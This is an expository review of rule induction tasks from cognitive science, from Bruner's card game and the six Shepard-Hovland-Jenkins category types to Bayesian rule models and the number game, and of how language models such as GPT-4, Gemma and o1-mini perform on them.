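# Rule induction tasks from cognitive science as tests of machine reasoning

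## What a rule induction task is and what it measures

In a rule induction task, a learner sees a few examples and has to work out the rule behind them. The learner may have to state the rule or only apply it to something new. Psychologists have used such tasks since the early twentieth century to study how people form concepts. AI researchers now use many of the same tasks to test whether a machine has learned an abstract rule or only a surface pattern. A surface pattern is a regularity in the particular materials that lets the machine answer correctly on them without learning the rule.

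One of the best-known versions is a card game that Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin described in their 1956 book *A Study of Thinking*. The experimenter lays out 81 cards. Each card shows one, two or three identical shapes (crosses, circles or squares) in a single color (green, red or black), with one, two or three borders around the edge. These four attributes have three values each, and every combination appears once. The experimenter chooses a hidden rule, such as "three green objects", and points out one card that fits it, the focus card. The player then picks any other card and learns only whether it fits. After each answer the player may guess the rule or pick again, and the game ends when the player states the rule correctly. The example rule is conjunctive, meaning that it joins its conditions with "and".

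Suppose the focus card has three green squares and one border. Each of its four attributes either belongs to the rule or does not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possibilities, or 15 without the empty rule that lets in every card. A careful player changes one attribute at a time:

| Card | Fits? | What follows | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three green squares, one border (focus card) | Yes | | 15 |
| Three green circles, one border | Yes | Shape is irrelevant | 7 |
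| Three red squares, one border | No | The colour must be green | 4 |
| Two green squares, one border | No | The number must be three | 2 |
| Three green squares, two borders | Yes | Borders are irrelevant | 1 |

Bruner, Goodnow and Austin called this strategy conservative focusing. It takes about as many picks as there are attributes and requires little memory. A bolder player may change two attributes at once, which they called focus gambling. Three green circles with two borders would have gotten a "yes", showing that neither shape nor borders mattered, but three red circles with one border would have gotten a "no" without showing which change caused it.

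Other players work with whole rules. In simultaneous scanning, the player keeps all fifteen rules in mind and picks cards to eliminate them systematically. In successive scanning, the player guesses one rule, tests it and revises it. Lyle (1974), in *Psychological Differentiation and Strategy Choice in Bruner's Concept Attainment Tasks*, notes that people seldom use simultaneous scanning. In his own pilot study, 16 of 29 people gathered cards that fit and looked for what those cards had in common, a strategy that is not on Bruner's list.

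Bruner and his colleagues thought people turned to focusing partly because scanning overloads memory. McGlynn (1967), in *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment*, tested the effect of memory by letting only some players use pencil and paper, and found no difference. But his players worked in pairs, which may have already reduced the load on memory.

In another version, the experimenter chooses the cards and the player only sees them with their labels. Most machine tests take this form. Players who choose their own cards need to pick ones that will be informative whichever answer comes back, and this version removes that skill from the task. Researchers have studied separately whether people have the skill, and in particular whether they try cards they expect to be rejected.

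### Why the examples are never enough

The player in the table had only fifteen rules to consider because the game allowed only conjunctive ones. Without that restriction, any subset of the 81 cards could be the experimenter's rule, and there are 2⁸¹ subsets, about 2.4 × 10²⁴. Each labelled card halves that number, so 2⁷⁶ subsets remain after the five cards in the table. Exactly half of those include any given unseen card, so the five examples on their own give no information about the sixth.

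The learner has to supply the assumptions needed to draw any conclusion about the sixth card. One of these assumptions is the hypothesis space, the set of all rules the learner can consider. If the space holds only conjunctive rules, each rule either fixes each of the four attributes at one of three values or leaves it open. This gives 4⁴ − 1 = 255 rules, and a single focus card cuts them to 15.

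A small hypothesis space still leaves ties. Say the experimenter shows these four cards:

- three green squares, one border: fits
- three green circles, one border: fits
- two red crosses, two borders: does not fit
- one black circle, three borders: does not fit

The rules "three green objects" and "one border" both fit all four example cards. Both are conjunctive rules (the second has a single condition), but a card with three green squares and two borders fits only the first. Until a learner sees a card that fits only one of the rules, favouring either is not a mistake. The choice depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the examples. A learner with a bias towards short rules would choose "one border". Many people would probably choose "three green objects", because borders look like decoration.

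An experimenter who marks "one border" as wrong is therefore checking whether the answer matches the rule the task's designer intended. This check is reasonable if the designer and learner share the same biases, and some designers write theirs down. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumptions behind ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles for machines. One is a simplicity principle: if a simple combination of basic ideas such as object, number and position fits the examples, it is a better description than a complicated one. Later work on logical categories measured simplicity by the length of a formula or by a probability over formulas.

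A hypothesis space can also be wrong for the problem. If the focus card is the same but the hidden rule is "green *or* three", a careful player who changes only the colour gets a "yes", because there are still three objects. Changing only the number also gets a "yes", because the objects are still green, and so does changing only the shape or the borders, which aren't part of the rule. After four "yes" answers, the player has to conclude that nothing on the card is relevant. The method works for "and" rules but doesn't work here. Bruner, Goodnow and Austin found that "or" rules were harder for people than "and" rules, and McGlynn's pairs used focusing less on "or" rules.

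### Rules and resemblance

Psychologists also have two accounts of how people sort things into categories without using a rule. On the prototype account, a learner summarizes the examples as a typical member of the category and judges new items by how close they are to it. On the exemplar account, the learner stores each example and compares new items with all of them. Both accounts describe similarity-based generalization, which means judging a new item by how much it resembles items already seen.

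The accounts predict different responses to an item that fits the rule but looks unlike the examples. For instance, the rule might be "three green objects", and the examples might be three green squares with one border, three green squares with two borders, and three green circles with one border. Two new cards are then introduced. Card A has three green crosses and three borders, and Card B has two green squares and one border.

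A learner who has the rule accepts A and rejects B without hesitation. A learner with a prototype has something like "three green squares, one border" in mind. Card A matches that on two attributes and card B on three, so B looks like the better member. The exemplar learner ends up in the same place: A shares two attributes with each of the three stored cards, six matches in all, while B shares three with the first and two with each of the others, which makes seven. (The two resemblance accounts differ from each other over oddities. A near-copy of one strange remembered example gets in on the exemplar account and may well stay out on the prototype account.)

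A person or machine can pass this test without using the rule. Learners may give some attributes more weight than others, and one who has come to attend only to colour and number will accept A and reject B by resemblance alone. Nobody could tell this learner from a rule-follower by their responses to these two cards. Experimenters have to keep changing the materials, in ways the learner has had no chance to adjust to, before the rule becomes the better explanation.

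Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, seem suited to judging resemblance, and there is an old dispute over whether they can represent rules at all. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A system that builds thoughts out of symbols has this property by default, since it can put the same parts together in another order, but a network does not. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents the argument as a dilemma, in which networks either fail to reproduce this behaviour or reproduce it by implementing a symbol system, which is then what explains the behaviour. Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, answered with a scheme that binds a vector for each role in a sentence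 to a vector for whatever fills the role. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) accepts his work as proof that networks can have such structure, but holds that they do not acquire it easily. Several other network models followed, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it unclear whether any of them met the challenge. The disagreement has continued since large language models arrived. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that the gap between networks and people is smaller than ever, and points out that people also follow rules imperfectly. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found that a network other researchers had trained specially to combine words by rule struggled with rules only slightly outside its training. They also insist that the original challenge was to explain why every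 mind that can think one such thought can also think the other. If they are right, no test score could settle the dispute.

### Giving the task to a machine

AI researchers adopted these tasks for more practical reasons. Each problem needs only a few examples and little background knowledge, so a player who knows colours, shapes and small numbers cannot fail for lack of facts. Answers are easy to mark because the designer knows the intended rule, though the border example above shows that this advantage is limited. Psychologists have also already run the experiments on people. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, value the detail of the human data, which records how learning proceeds and which mistakes people make on the way, so researchers can check whether a machine makes mistakes in the same places. They add that the materials are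 unlikely to resemble the text a language model trained on. This reduces the risk of contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data.

Loo and colleagues' experiment descends from the card game. The objects vary in size, colour and shape, and the learner must work out what a made-up adjective such as "wudsy" means. It might mean "blue", or "blue or small, but not both", or "the only medium-sized object in its set". People in the original study saw one to five objects at a time, selected the ones they thought were wudsy and then got feedback. For the language models, Loo and colleagues described each object in words, such as "medium blue rectangle", and included the descriptions and their correct labels in the model's input.

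Those are in-context examples, which are examples in a language model's input from which it must generalize without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anything the model learns about "wudsy" comes from that input and doesn't carry over to a new input without the examples. Researchers call a test zero-shot when the input has instructions but no worked examples.

Many of the later results also depend on whether the model is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), developers usually start with an ordinary language model and train it further on selected examples of written-out reasoning. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for correctly solving problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's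 R1 were early reasoning models.

The written steps matter because a model that must answer immediately can do only a limited amount of computation, and theorists have found many step-by-step problems that need more. A model that can write first can propose a rule, test it on each example, drop it and propose another, much as a successive scanner does with the cards. Researchers can also limit how much a model writes. The same model may fail a problem under a low limit and solve it under a high one, so a score is hard to interpret without the limit.

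### Performance and competence

When a model's score changes though only its word limit has changed, it is unclear what the score measures. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, a subject's score on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics. For example, a native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

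Competence, what someone knows or is able to do, can exceed performance, what their behavior shows. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses infants as an example. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them objects resting on a surface and objects floating in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, which suggests that they expected those objects to fall.

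Similar allowances have helped language models. Millière and Rathkopf recount a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had taken the test zero-shot. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' input, they did as well as people or better. Such allowances are not always enough. Firestone gives the counterexample of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whose vocal tract could not produce English. His trainers taught him sign language instead, but he never acquired its grammar.

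Models can also perform better than their competence warrants, and on rule induction tasks this is harder to detect because the answers can all be correct. Beger and colleagues gave models a puzzle whose intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a strip, with the colours represented as numbers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced the right answer, but its stated rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This rule fits every example in the puzzle, and Beger and colleagues call it unintended rather than incorrect.

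How much Claude's rule counts against the model depends on what the puzzle was meant to test. Millière and Rathkopf warn against treating a method as incompetent because people would not use it. A machine with its own general way of adding numbers can still add. By that standard, the problem with Claude's rule is that it is too narrow. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so if an experimenter reassigns them, the rule can return a different colour even though the middle of the strip is in the same place.

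## Categories defined by logical rules

Bruner and his colleagues found that "or" rules were harder than "and" rules, but conditions can combine in many other ways. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins used a set of objects small enough that they could compare every possible kind of rule for dividing it in half. The objects had three features with two values each, for example shape (square or triangle), colour (black or white) and size (large or small). This gives eight objects, four of which belong to the category.

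There are 70 ways to pick four objects out of eight, but most of them repeat the same problem with the features swapped. A learner who has to find "squares" faces the same task as one who has to find "black objects". Without the repeats, six types remain. Here are three of them:

| Object | Type I | Type II | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large black square | in | in | in |
| Small black square | in | in | out |
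| Large white square | in | out | out |
| Small white square | in | out | in |
| Large black triangle | out | out | out |
| Small black triangle | out | out | in |
| Large white triangle | out | in | in |
| Small white triangle | out | in | out |

The type I category contains all the squares. Type II contains the black squares and the white triangles. Size is irrelevant, but shape is no help without colour, because only half the squares belong to the category. In type VI, changing any one feature of an object moves it into or out of the category. A learner who overlooks one feature can only guess, and most people memorize the objects one by one.

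Types III, IV and V are single-feature rules with exceptions. A type V category might contain every square except the small white one, plus the small white triangle. A type IV category might contain every object with at least two of the properties square, black and large. A type III category might contain large squares and small black objects.

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins found that people made the fewest errors on type I, more on type II, more still on types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and the most on type VI. They had only six subjects, but Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues found the same order when they repeated the experiment with 120 students in *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* (1994). Each student learned two of the types, which gave 40 learners per type. The students saw one object at a time, assigned it to a category and found out whether they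 were right. They stopped after four error-free rounds of the eight objects, or after 400 trials. Over the 400 trials, counting students who had finished as making no more errors, the error rate was 1.0% for type I, 3.2% for type II, between 6.1% and 7.5% for types III to V, and 14.3% for type VI.

People find type II easier than types III to V, although several models based on resemblance predicted that it would be harder. Three objects differ from the large black square in just one feature, and in type II two of those three are in the other category, so a learner who went by overall resemblance should find it confusing. Shepard and his colleagues suggested that people learn to ignore size in type II, which leaves only four distinct things to sort. In types III to V they have to attend to all three features.

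This explanation doesn't require rules. John Kruschke's ALCOVE model is a version of the exemplar account that also learns how much weight to give each feature. It did best of the four models that Nosofsky and colleagues fitted to their learning curves. Results with "integral" features, which people cannot easily attend to one at a time, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, also support the attention account. For these, *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (2014) gives the order from easiest to hardest as I, IV, III, V, II, VI, with type II now second hardest.

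### The length of the shortest formula

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, offered a different explanation. He proposed that a category is hard to learn in proportion to its Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest formula that picks out its members. The formula may use "and", "or" and "not", and its length is the number of times it mentions a feature. For the three types in the table, the formulas are:

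- **Type I:** square. Length 1.
- **Type II:** (black and square) or (white and triangle). Length 4.
- **Type VI:** (square and ((black and large) or (white and small))) or (triangle and ((black and small) or (white and large))). Length 10.

Listing a category's four members in full always takes 12 mentions of a feature, three for each object. The description of type I can be shortened from 12 mentions to 1, while that of type VI can hardly be shortened. Feldman gave types III, IV and V a length of 6 each, so his lengths exactly matched the order of difficulty for people.

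He then tested the idea on 41 types of category with three or four features. The objects were drawings of amoebas that differed in features such as the size and number of their nuclei. People studied a screen with all the members in the upper half and all the non-members in the lower half for up to 20 seconds, then sorted the amoebas one at a time. Their accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. They also did better when the smaller of the two groups was labelled as the category. Together, formula length and labelling explained about half the variation in accuracy.

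The labelling effect may also be why "or" rules are harder than "and" rules, even though they are the same length. Of the four combinations of two colours and two shapes, "black and square" picks out one and "black or square" picks out three. Both rules split the combinations into a group of one and a group of three, but the "or" rule makes the larger group the category.

However, the match to the six types relies on some formulas that are not the shortest. No efficient method exists for finding the shortest formula, so Feldman used approximate methods, which sometimes gave longer ones. The type III example above, "(large and square) or (small and black)", has a length of 4. A type IV category needs only 5, as in "(square and (black or large)) or (black and large)". The corrected lengths for types I to VI are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. Types II and III therefore have the same length, yet people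 make nearly twice as many errors on type III.

Length also depends on which connectives the formula may use. If "if and only if" is allowed, type II becomes "black if and only if square", with length 2, and type VI becomes "square if and only if (black if and only if large)", with length 3. Type VI would then be among the easier categories, which it plainly isn't for people.

### Adding probabilities

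Formula length predicts how hard a category is, but it doesn't predict what a learner will do after seeing only some of the objects, or if some of the labels are wrong. Feldman later joined a group that built a model to do both. In *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (2008), Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues treat learning as a calculation of how probable each formula is, given the labelled examples:

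P(F | examples) ∝ P(F) × e^(−bQ(F))

P(F) is the prior probability of a formula F, meaning its probability before the learner has seen any examples. Q(F) is the number of examples that F misclassifies, and b sets how much each error lowers the formula's probability. Errors never rule a formula out completely, because any example might be a mistake or an oddity.

The prior comes from a grammar that builds formulas through a series of choices. A definition has one or more alternatives (joined by "or"), and each alternative has one or more conditions (joined by "and"). For each condition, the grammar selects a feature and then a value. The probability of a formula is the product of the probabilities of its choices. Longer formulas take more choices, so they generally have lower priors. Goodman and colleagues averaged over all possible values of the choice probabilities instead of fixing them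 by hand.

They illustrate the model with nine labelled examples from a well-known 1978 experiment, in which the objects have four features. In concrete form, the examples might look like this:

| Example | Label | "Squares" | "Large squares, or black objects without a border" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large black square, border | in | in | in |
| Large white square, border | in | in | in |
| Large white square, no border | in | in | in |
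| Small black square, no border | in | in | in |
| Large black triangle, no border | in | **out** | in |
| Small black square, border | out | **in** | out |
| Large black triangle, border | out | out | out |
| Small white triangle, no border | out | out | out |
| Small white triangle, border | out | out | out |

The short rule gets two examples wrong (in bold) and the long rule gets none. To build "squares", the grammar adds one alternative and stops, which contributes a factor of 1/6. (If the chance of adding another alternative is p, this is the average of p(1 − p) over all values of p.) Adding one condition and stopping contributes another 1/6, picking shape out of four features contributes 1/4, and picking "square" over "triangle" contributes 1/2. The product is 1/288. Goodman and colleagues print half this value, but their equation gives 1/288. The same calculation for the long rule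 gives 1/12 × 1/105 × 1/840 × 1/16, or about 1 in 17 million.

The short rule therefore starts out 58,800 times more probable than the long one. With b = 1, its two errors divide that lead by e², about 7.4, so after one pass through the examples it is still roughly 8,000 times more probable. In this model, repeating the examples has the same effect as raising b, and each further pass divides the lead by another 7.4. The long rule becomes more probable on the sixth pass. People also tend to rely on simple, imperfect rules early in learning and on more complicated ones later.

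To classify a new object, the model averages the classifications given by all the formulas, weighting each by the formula's probability. A large black square without a border is not among the nine examples, but it satisfies nearly all of the probable rules, so the model puts it in the category with near certainty. People put it there 82% of the time, more often than any other new object. Psychologists had often taken such graded judgments as evidence that people compare objects with a typical member. The model produces graded judgments from all-or-nothing rules, so such judgments can't show whether people use rules or resemblance.

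Goodman and colleagues also applied the model to the six types. With b = 3, the predicted error rates are in the human order:

| Type | Human errors | Feldman's length | Corrected length | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.0% | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| II | 3.2% | 4 | 4 | 17% |
| III | 6.1% | 6 | 4 | 24% |
| IV | 6.5% | 6 | 5 | 24% |
| V | 7.5% | 6 | 6 | 25% |
| VI | 14.3% | 10 | 10 | 48% |

The model separates types II and III even though their formulas are equally long, partly because its prior favours formulas that reuse features. This makes the type II formula a third more probable than the type III one. With b = 1, however, the model predicts that type II is harder than types III, IV and V. People show this reversal when the features are hard to separate, and so do rhesus monkeys. Goodman and colleagues were unsure whether their model had explained the reversal or matched it by accident.

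Neural networks can learn the same order of difficulty from suitable training. The network in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) was trained on rules drawn from a prior of this kind and then showed both the human order and the reversal at low values of b. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024) instead trained a network on category problems written by a language model. That network also found the harder types harder, but it stopped improving after four blocks of trials, while people kept improving on most types until the end. In the same study, the network explained human category learning better than a language model did. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) also trained a network on problems written by a language model. As of December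 2026, there appear to be no published results for a current language model learning the six types itself.

### The "wudsy" experiment

Psychologists call a model like Goodman's a probabilistic language of thought. It treats rules as formulas built from logical parts and ranks them by probability. Since the length of a formula depends on the parts available, how hard people find different rules should hint at which parts they have. *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) used this idea in a much larger experiment.

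The rule "red or square, but not both" takes a longer formula than "red or square" if the only operations are "and", "or" and "not". If people have "one or the other but not both" (XOR) as a basic operation, the two rules are equally short and should be equally easy. So if people find the XOR rule harder, that is evidence that XOR isn't basic for them.

The original "wudsy" study tested 112 rules with 1,596 participants. For each rule, a participant saw 25 sets of objects, about 75 objects in all. "And", "or", "not" and similar connectives are enough to express 34 of the rules. The other 78 also need quantifiers, the logical counterparts of words like "every" and "some", because they depend on the other objects in the set, as in "the only blue object" or "the same colour as a triangle". These rules are difficult for a learner that remembers only single objects, because a small blue circle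 can fit the rule in one set and not in the next.

Piantadosi and colleagues built versions of the Bayesian model with different logical parts and checked which version best predicted people's answers, set by set. A single connective, "not both", is enough to build every rule in the first group, but the versions that fitted people best had a larger, partly redundant set of connectives. They also had quantifiers that range over objects, but not the more powerful kind that range over groups. The participants were adults, so these parts needn't be innate. The conclusion depends on the assumption that people prefer short formulas.

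A model with a fixed list of parts can only learn rules that those parts can express. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, showed this with two new rules, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour". Sixteen people learned them quickly, the second after about three sets. A Bayesian model with 28 logical parts, selected by the creator of the original rule set, could not learn either rule because its parts could not express them. Ellis's own system learned both by using a language model to propose rules in English and then ranking them by Bayesian probability.

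### Language models on the same rules

Loo and colleagues left out the Bayesian machinery and gave the whole task to language models. In the first of their four experiments, ten models labelled the objects set by set. The second experiment used only GPT-4, which now had to state its current rule before labelling each new set. The table gives accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when learners have had the most evidence:

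| Learner | 34 rules without quantifiers | 78 rules with quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4, labels only | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4, stating its rule first | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 7B (Google) | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) | 95.3% | 75.4% |
| Bayesian model | 99.4% | 88.1% |

On rules without quantifiers, the best language models did at least as well as the average person. On rules with quantifiers, only Gemma came close to the human average. Because people's scores varied widely, Loo and colleagues also compared scores rule by rule. GPT-4 fell in the bottom quarter of human scores on 17.0% of the rules and Gemma on 12.5%, compared with about 18% for a randomly chosen person.

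The rules GPT-4 stated are harder to reconcile with these scores. Loo and colleagues translated them into computer code and checked them against the labels. After the last set, GPT-4's rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44.1% of the rules without quantifiers, compared with 82.4% for the Bayesian model's most probable rule. For rules with quantifiers, GPT-4 never stated an equivalent rule, while the Bayesian model found one for 22.7% of them. Yet GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rules about 96% of the time.

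A wrong rule can still label most objects correctly. One of the true rules was "circle implies blue", which includes everything except circles of other colours. GPT-4 gave "rectangle or triangle", which is wrong only for blue circles. These are uncommon, so the rule matched 93% of the labels. The Bayesian model arrived at the same rule. Other GPT-4 rules were correct but longer than necessary, such as "blue or (yellow or green circle)" for "circle or blue". GPT-4 seems to have kept adding descriptions of objects that had turned out to be wudsy. This works tolerably for many "or" rules but badly for XOR. For "circle or blue, but not both", its final rule included only large green circles and medium yellow circles, and matched 71% of the labels.

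GPT-4 does even worse when membership depends on the rest of the set. For "one of the smallest", its final rule was a list of large objects, medium triangles and small rectangles and triangles, which accounted for just 35% of the labels. None of its final rules used a quantifier. Loo and colleagues suggest that people and models may both assume that a sorting task wouldn't involve such rules. That may be true of people, but GPT-4 had at least a hint, because its instructions said that the rule might take the other objects in the group into account.

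GPT-4's 98.7% and 44.1% accuracies come from different runs, so they don't show that it could not state rules it was successfully using. When GPT-4 had to state a rule, its accuracy was 93.4%. Loo and colleagues take the 96% agreement between the stated rules and the labels as a sign that both come from the same internal representation. However, GPT-4 wrote each rule before it wrote the labels, so it could have read the rule and applied it. The agreement doesn't show how GPT-4 labelled objects in the first experiment, where it stated no rule and was more accurate.

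There is no human figure to compare with the 44.1%. Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants to describe their rules, but the descriptions were much vaguer than the rules people seemed to be applying, and the researchers did not report the results. People may also be using long lists of exceptions. If they are, their preference for short formulas is weaker than the models from Feldman to Piantadosi assume.

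### Do language models learn the way people do?

The other two experiments tested whether a language model makes the same mistakes as people at the same points in learning. Loo and colleagues used Gemma, because its weights are public, and trained it further on the human answers. If 70% of people had called an object wudsy, the training moved Gemma's probability for "True" towards 70%. They then tested it on new lists of objects for the same 112 rules. Gemma accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 81% for Ellis's system. It also accounted for significantly more than the Bayesian model when the two were compared rule by rule.

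A version of Gemma trained on the correct labels was 92.7% accurate but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation in human answers, so a model can evidently learn the rules well without learning them as people do. Likewise, the Bayesian model was a worse model of people because it learned some rules that they generally failed to learn.

Gemma might have learned shortcuts specific to each rule, so in the fourth experiment Loo and colleagues left 20 of the 112 rules out of its training. It predicted people's answers on those 20 about as well as the version trained on all 112, but the left-out rules shared parts with the others. Training made almost no difference on Ellis's two colour-counting rules, which use parts found nowhere else in the set.

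Loo and colleagues conclude that language models may embody a new theory of human concepts. Gemma fits human behavior better than the symbolic model does, and GPT-4 produces different rules from the symbolic model. In their view, this answers the old objection that a network either fails at rules or merely implements a symbol system. The logical parts inside a language model might resemble "and" and "or" without being identical to them, and the same could be true of people.

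The evidence for this is weaker than the fit suggests. One model stated the rules and another matched the human learning curves, so neither has been shown to do both. Gemma's fit also depended on training with human answers. The Bayesian model's settings were fitted to human answers too, but Gemma's training adjusted about 2% of its weights, which is over a hundred million numbers. Most importantly, a theory of human concepts ought to name their parts. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model's "or" is the logical one. They also can't tell whether the model differs from the Bayesian model in its parts or in how it searches for rules. They have a good predictor of human answers, but turning it into a theory would require finding those parts inside the network.

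Even GPT-4's accuracy is somewhat uncertain. Ellis had tested it on the same objects and rules and found it much less accurate than people. His prompt grouped the objects by label and gave examples of possible rules, while Loo and colleagues listed each object with its label beside it. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the two studies. When Loo and colleagues tested GPT-4 again in March 2025, it still scored 98.7% on the rules without quantifiers, but fell from 73.7% to 69.3% on the rules with them.

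All the language models in these experiments date from early 2024 or before, and none was a reasoning model. As of December 2026, no results for newer models on the 112 rules appear to have been published. GPT-4's trouble with quantifiers is therefore weak evidence about current models. A reasoning model could check a draft rule against the labels before answering and drop it if it accounted for only 35% of them.

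## Number concepts and list functions

In the tasks described so far, the learner saw both objects that fit the rule and objects that did not. People often have to learn only from examples that fit. For instance, a parent points out cats to a child but seldom lists the animals that aren't cats. The number game tests this kind of learning with a hidden set of whole numbers from 1 to 100, such as the odd numbers or the numbers from 30 to 45. The learner sees a few numbers from the set and judges which others belong.

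In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum showed eight people either one or four members of a set of numbers and asked them to rate how likely each of 30 other numbers was to belong to it. Given only 16, people rated most numbers about equally, but rated those that resembled 16 slightly higher. For example, they rated 8 higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the other powers of two close to certain and all other numbers close to impossible. Given 16, 23, 19 and 20, they gave lower ratings to numbers farther from the examples, and the ratings fell below one half about two or three numbers beyond them.

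### The size principle

The powers-of-two answer needs explaining, because 16, 8, 2 and 64 are also even numbers, and numbers below 80. Tenenbaum's explanation assumes that the experimenter draws the examples at random from the hidden set. If the set h has |h| members, each has a probability of 1/|h| of coming up on any draw. For n examples that all belong to h, this gives

P(examples | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ

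If any example lies outside h, the probability of the examples under h is zero. Among sets that contain all the examples, smaller ones are favored because each of their members is more likely to be drawn, and this advantage multiplies with every example. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. For instance, four random draws from the even numbers are unlikely to all be powers of two, so four such examples favor the powers of two over the even numbers as the hidden set.

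The table shows how well some hypotheses predict the examples, relative to "even numbers". It leaves 1 out of the powers of two.

| Hypothesis | Members | After 16 | After 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Numbers from 2 to 64 | 63 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Square numbers | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 8.3 | 4,823 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Powers of two except 4 and 32 | 4 | 12.5 | 24,414 |

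After one example, the likelihood of "powers of two" is 50/6, or about 8, times that of "even numbers". After four, it is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as high. But the last two rows have even higher likelihoods, and the last is just a list of the four examples, which size alone would always favour.

The prior probabilities prevent this. Tenenbaum's model has 5,083 hypotheses, of which 5,050 are intervals such as "16 to 23" and the other 33 are arithmetical sets such as squares or multiples of ten. The arithmetical sets share half the prior probability equally, so "even numbers" and "powers of two" have the same prior. "Powers of two except 32" is not in the model, so its prior is effectively zero. A prior over formulas could penalize exceptions without ruling them out, since each exception makes the formula longer. It would only have to make the plain rule a little over twice as probable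 as the version without 32, and a little over five times as probable as the version without 4 and 32. The version without 32 could still become the more probable one, because each further draw that misses 32 multiplies its odds against the plain rule by 6/5. After 20 such draws the odds would be 38 to 1, and a sensible learner would by then suspect that 32 really is missing.

Tenenbaum's model, like Goodman's, weights every hypothesis by its probability when judging a new item. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, one hypothesis has nearly all the probability, so the judgments are all-or-nothing. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, the smallest interval that fits is 16 to 23, with eight members. The interval from 15 to 24 has ten, which makes the examples only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4, times less likely. Many overlapping intervals therefore remain plausible, and the ratings fall off gradually. The same calculation can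 thus produce judgments that seem to follow a rule or to depend on resemblance, depending on the examples. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version that ignored the sizes of the sets accounted for 74%, and one that always chose the smallest set that fit accounted for 47%.

All of this depends on the numbers being drawn at random from the set itself. If the experimenter had picked numbers from the whole range and then announced which ones belonged, the announcements would have been equally likely under every set that fit them. That is why the size of a set played no part in the models of labelled categories.

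The order of the examples also affects people's answers but not the formula's result. In an experiment by Thaker and colleagues, people who first saw 30, 31 and 33 settled on numbers around 30, and largely kept to that idea when 24, 21, 36 and 39 followed. When 31 came near the end instead, people settled on multiples of three and disregarded it. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this with a model that holds a limited pool of hypotheses and revises them as examples arrive. Participants who had to memorize three unrelated numbers during the task kept more strongly to their first idea, and shrinking the model's pool from 70 hypotheses to 20 had the same effect.

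### Language models in the number game

Ellis also applied his system to the number game. Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained on computer code, takes the examples and writes up to 100 descriptions of the hidden set in English. It then translates each description into a short program. Running the program on every number from 1 to 100 gives the set's members and size. The system weights each description by its prior probability and by the size principle, with a small allowance for examples that don't fit. The prior comes from a language model, which assigns higher probability to more natural descriptions.

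After Ellis tuned the prior to human judgments, 50 to 100 English descriptions were enough to fit people's ratings on held-out numbers very closely. The fit was worse when the hypotheses were programs from the start. When Ellis asked GPT-4 directly whether each number belonged, its judgments were quite unlike people's. He points out that this doesn't make GPT-4 wrong, since there is no fact about whether 30 belongs with 60.

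Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, tested an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-mini, on 255 sets of examples. They asked for a yes or no on every number from 1 to 100 and repeated this ten times. Given a single example, o1-mini rarely accepted any other number. A learner that always chose the smallest set would do the same, because the smallest set containing a number is that number alone. Of the simplified Bayesian models Bazigaran and Sohn fitted, the one that always picks the set with the highest likelihood matched o1-mini best and people worst. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the full Bayesian model as people were.

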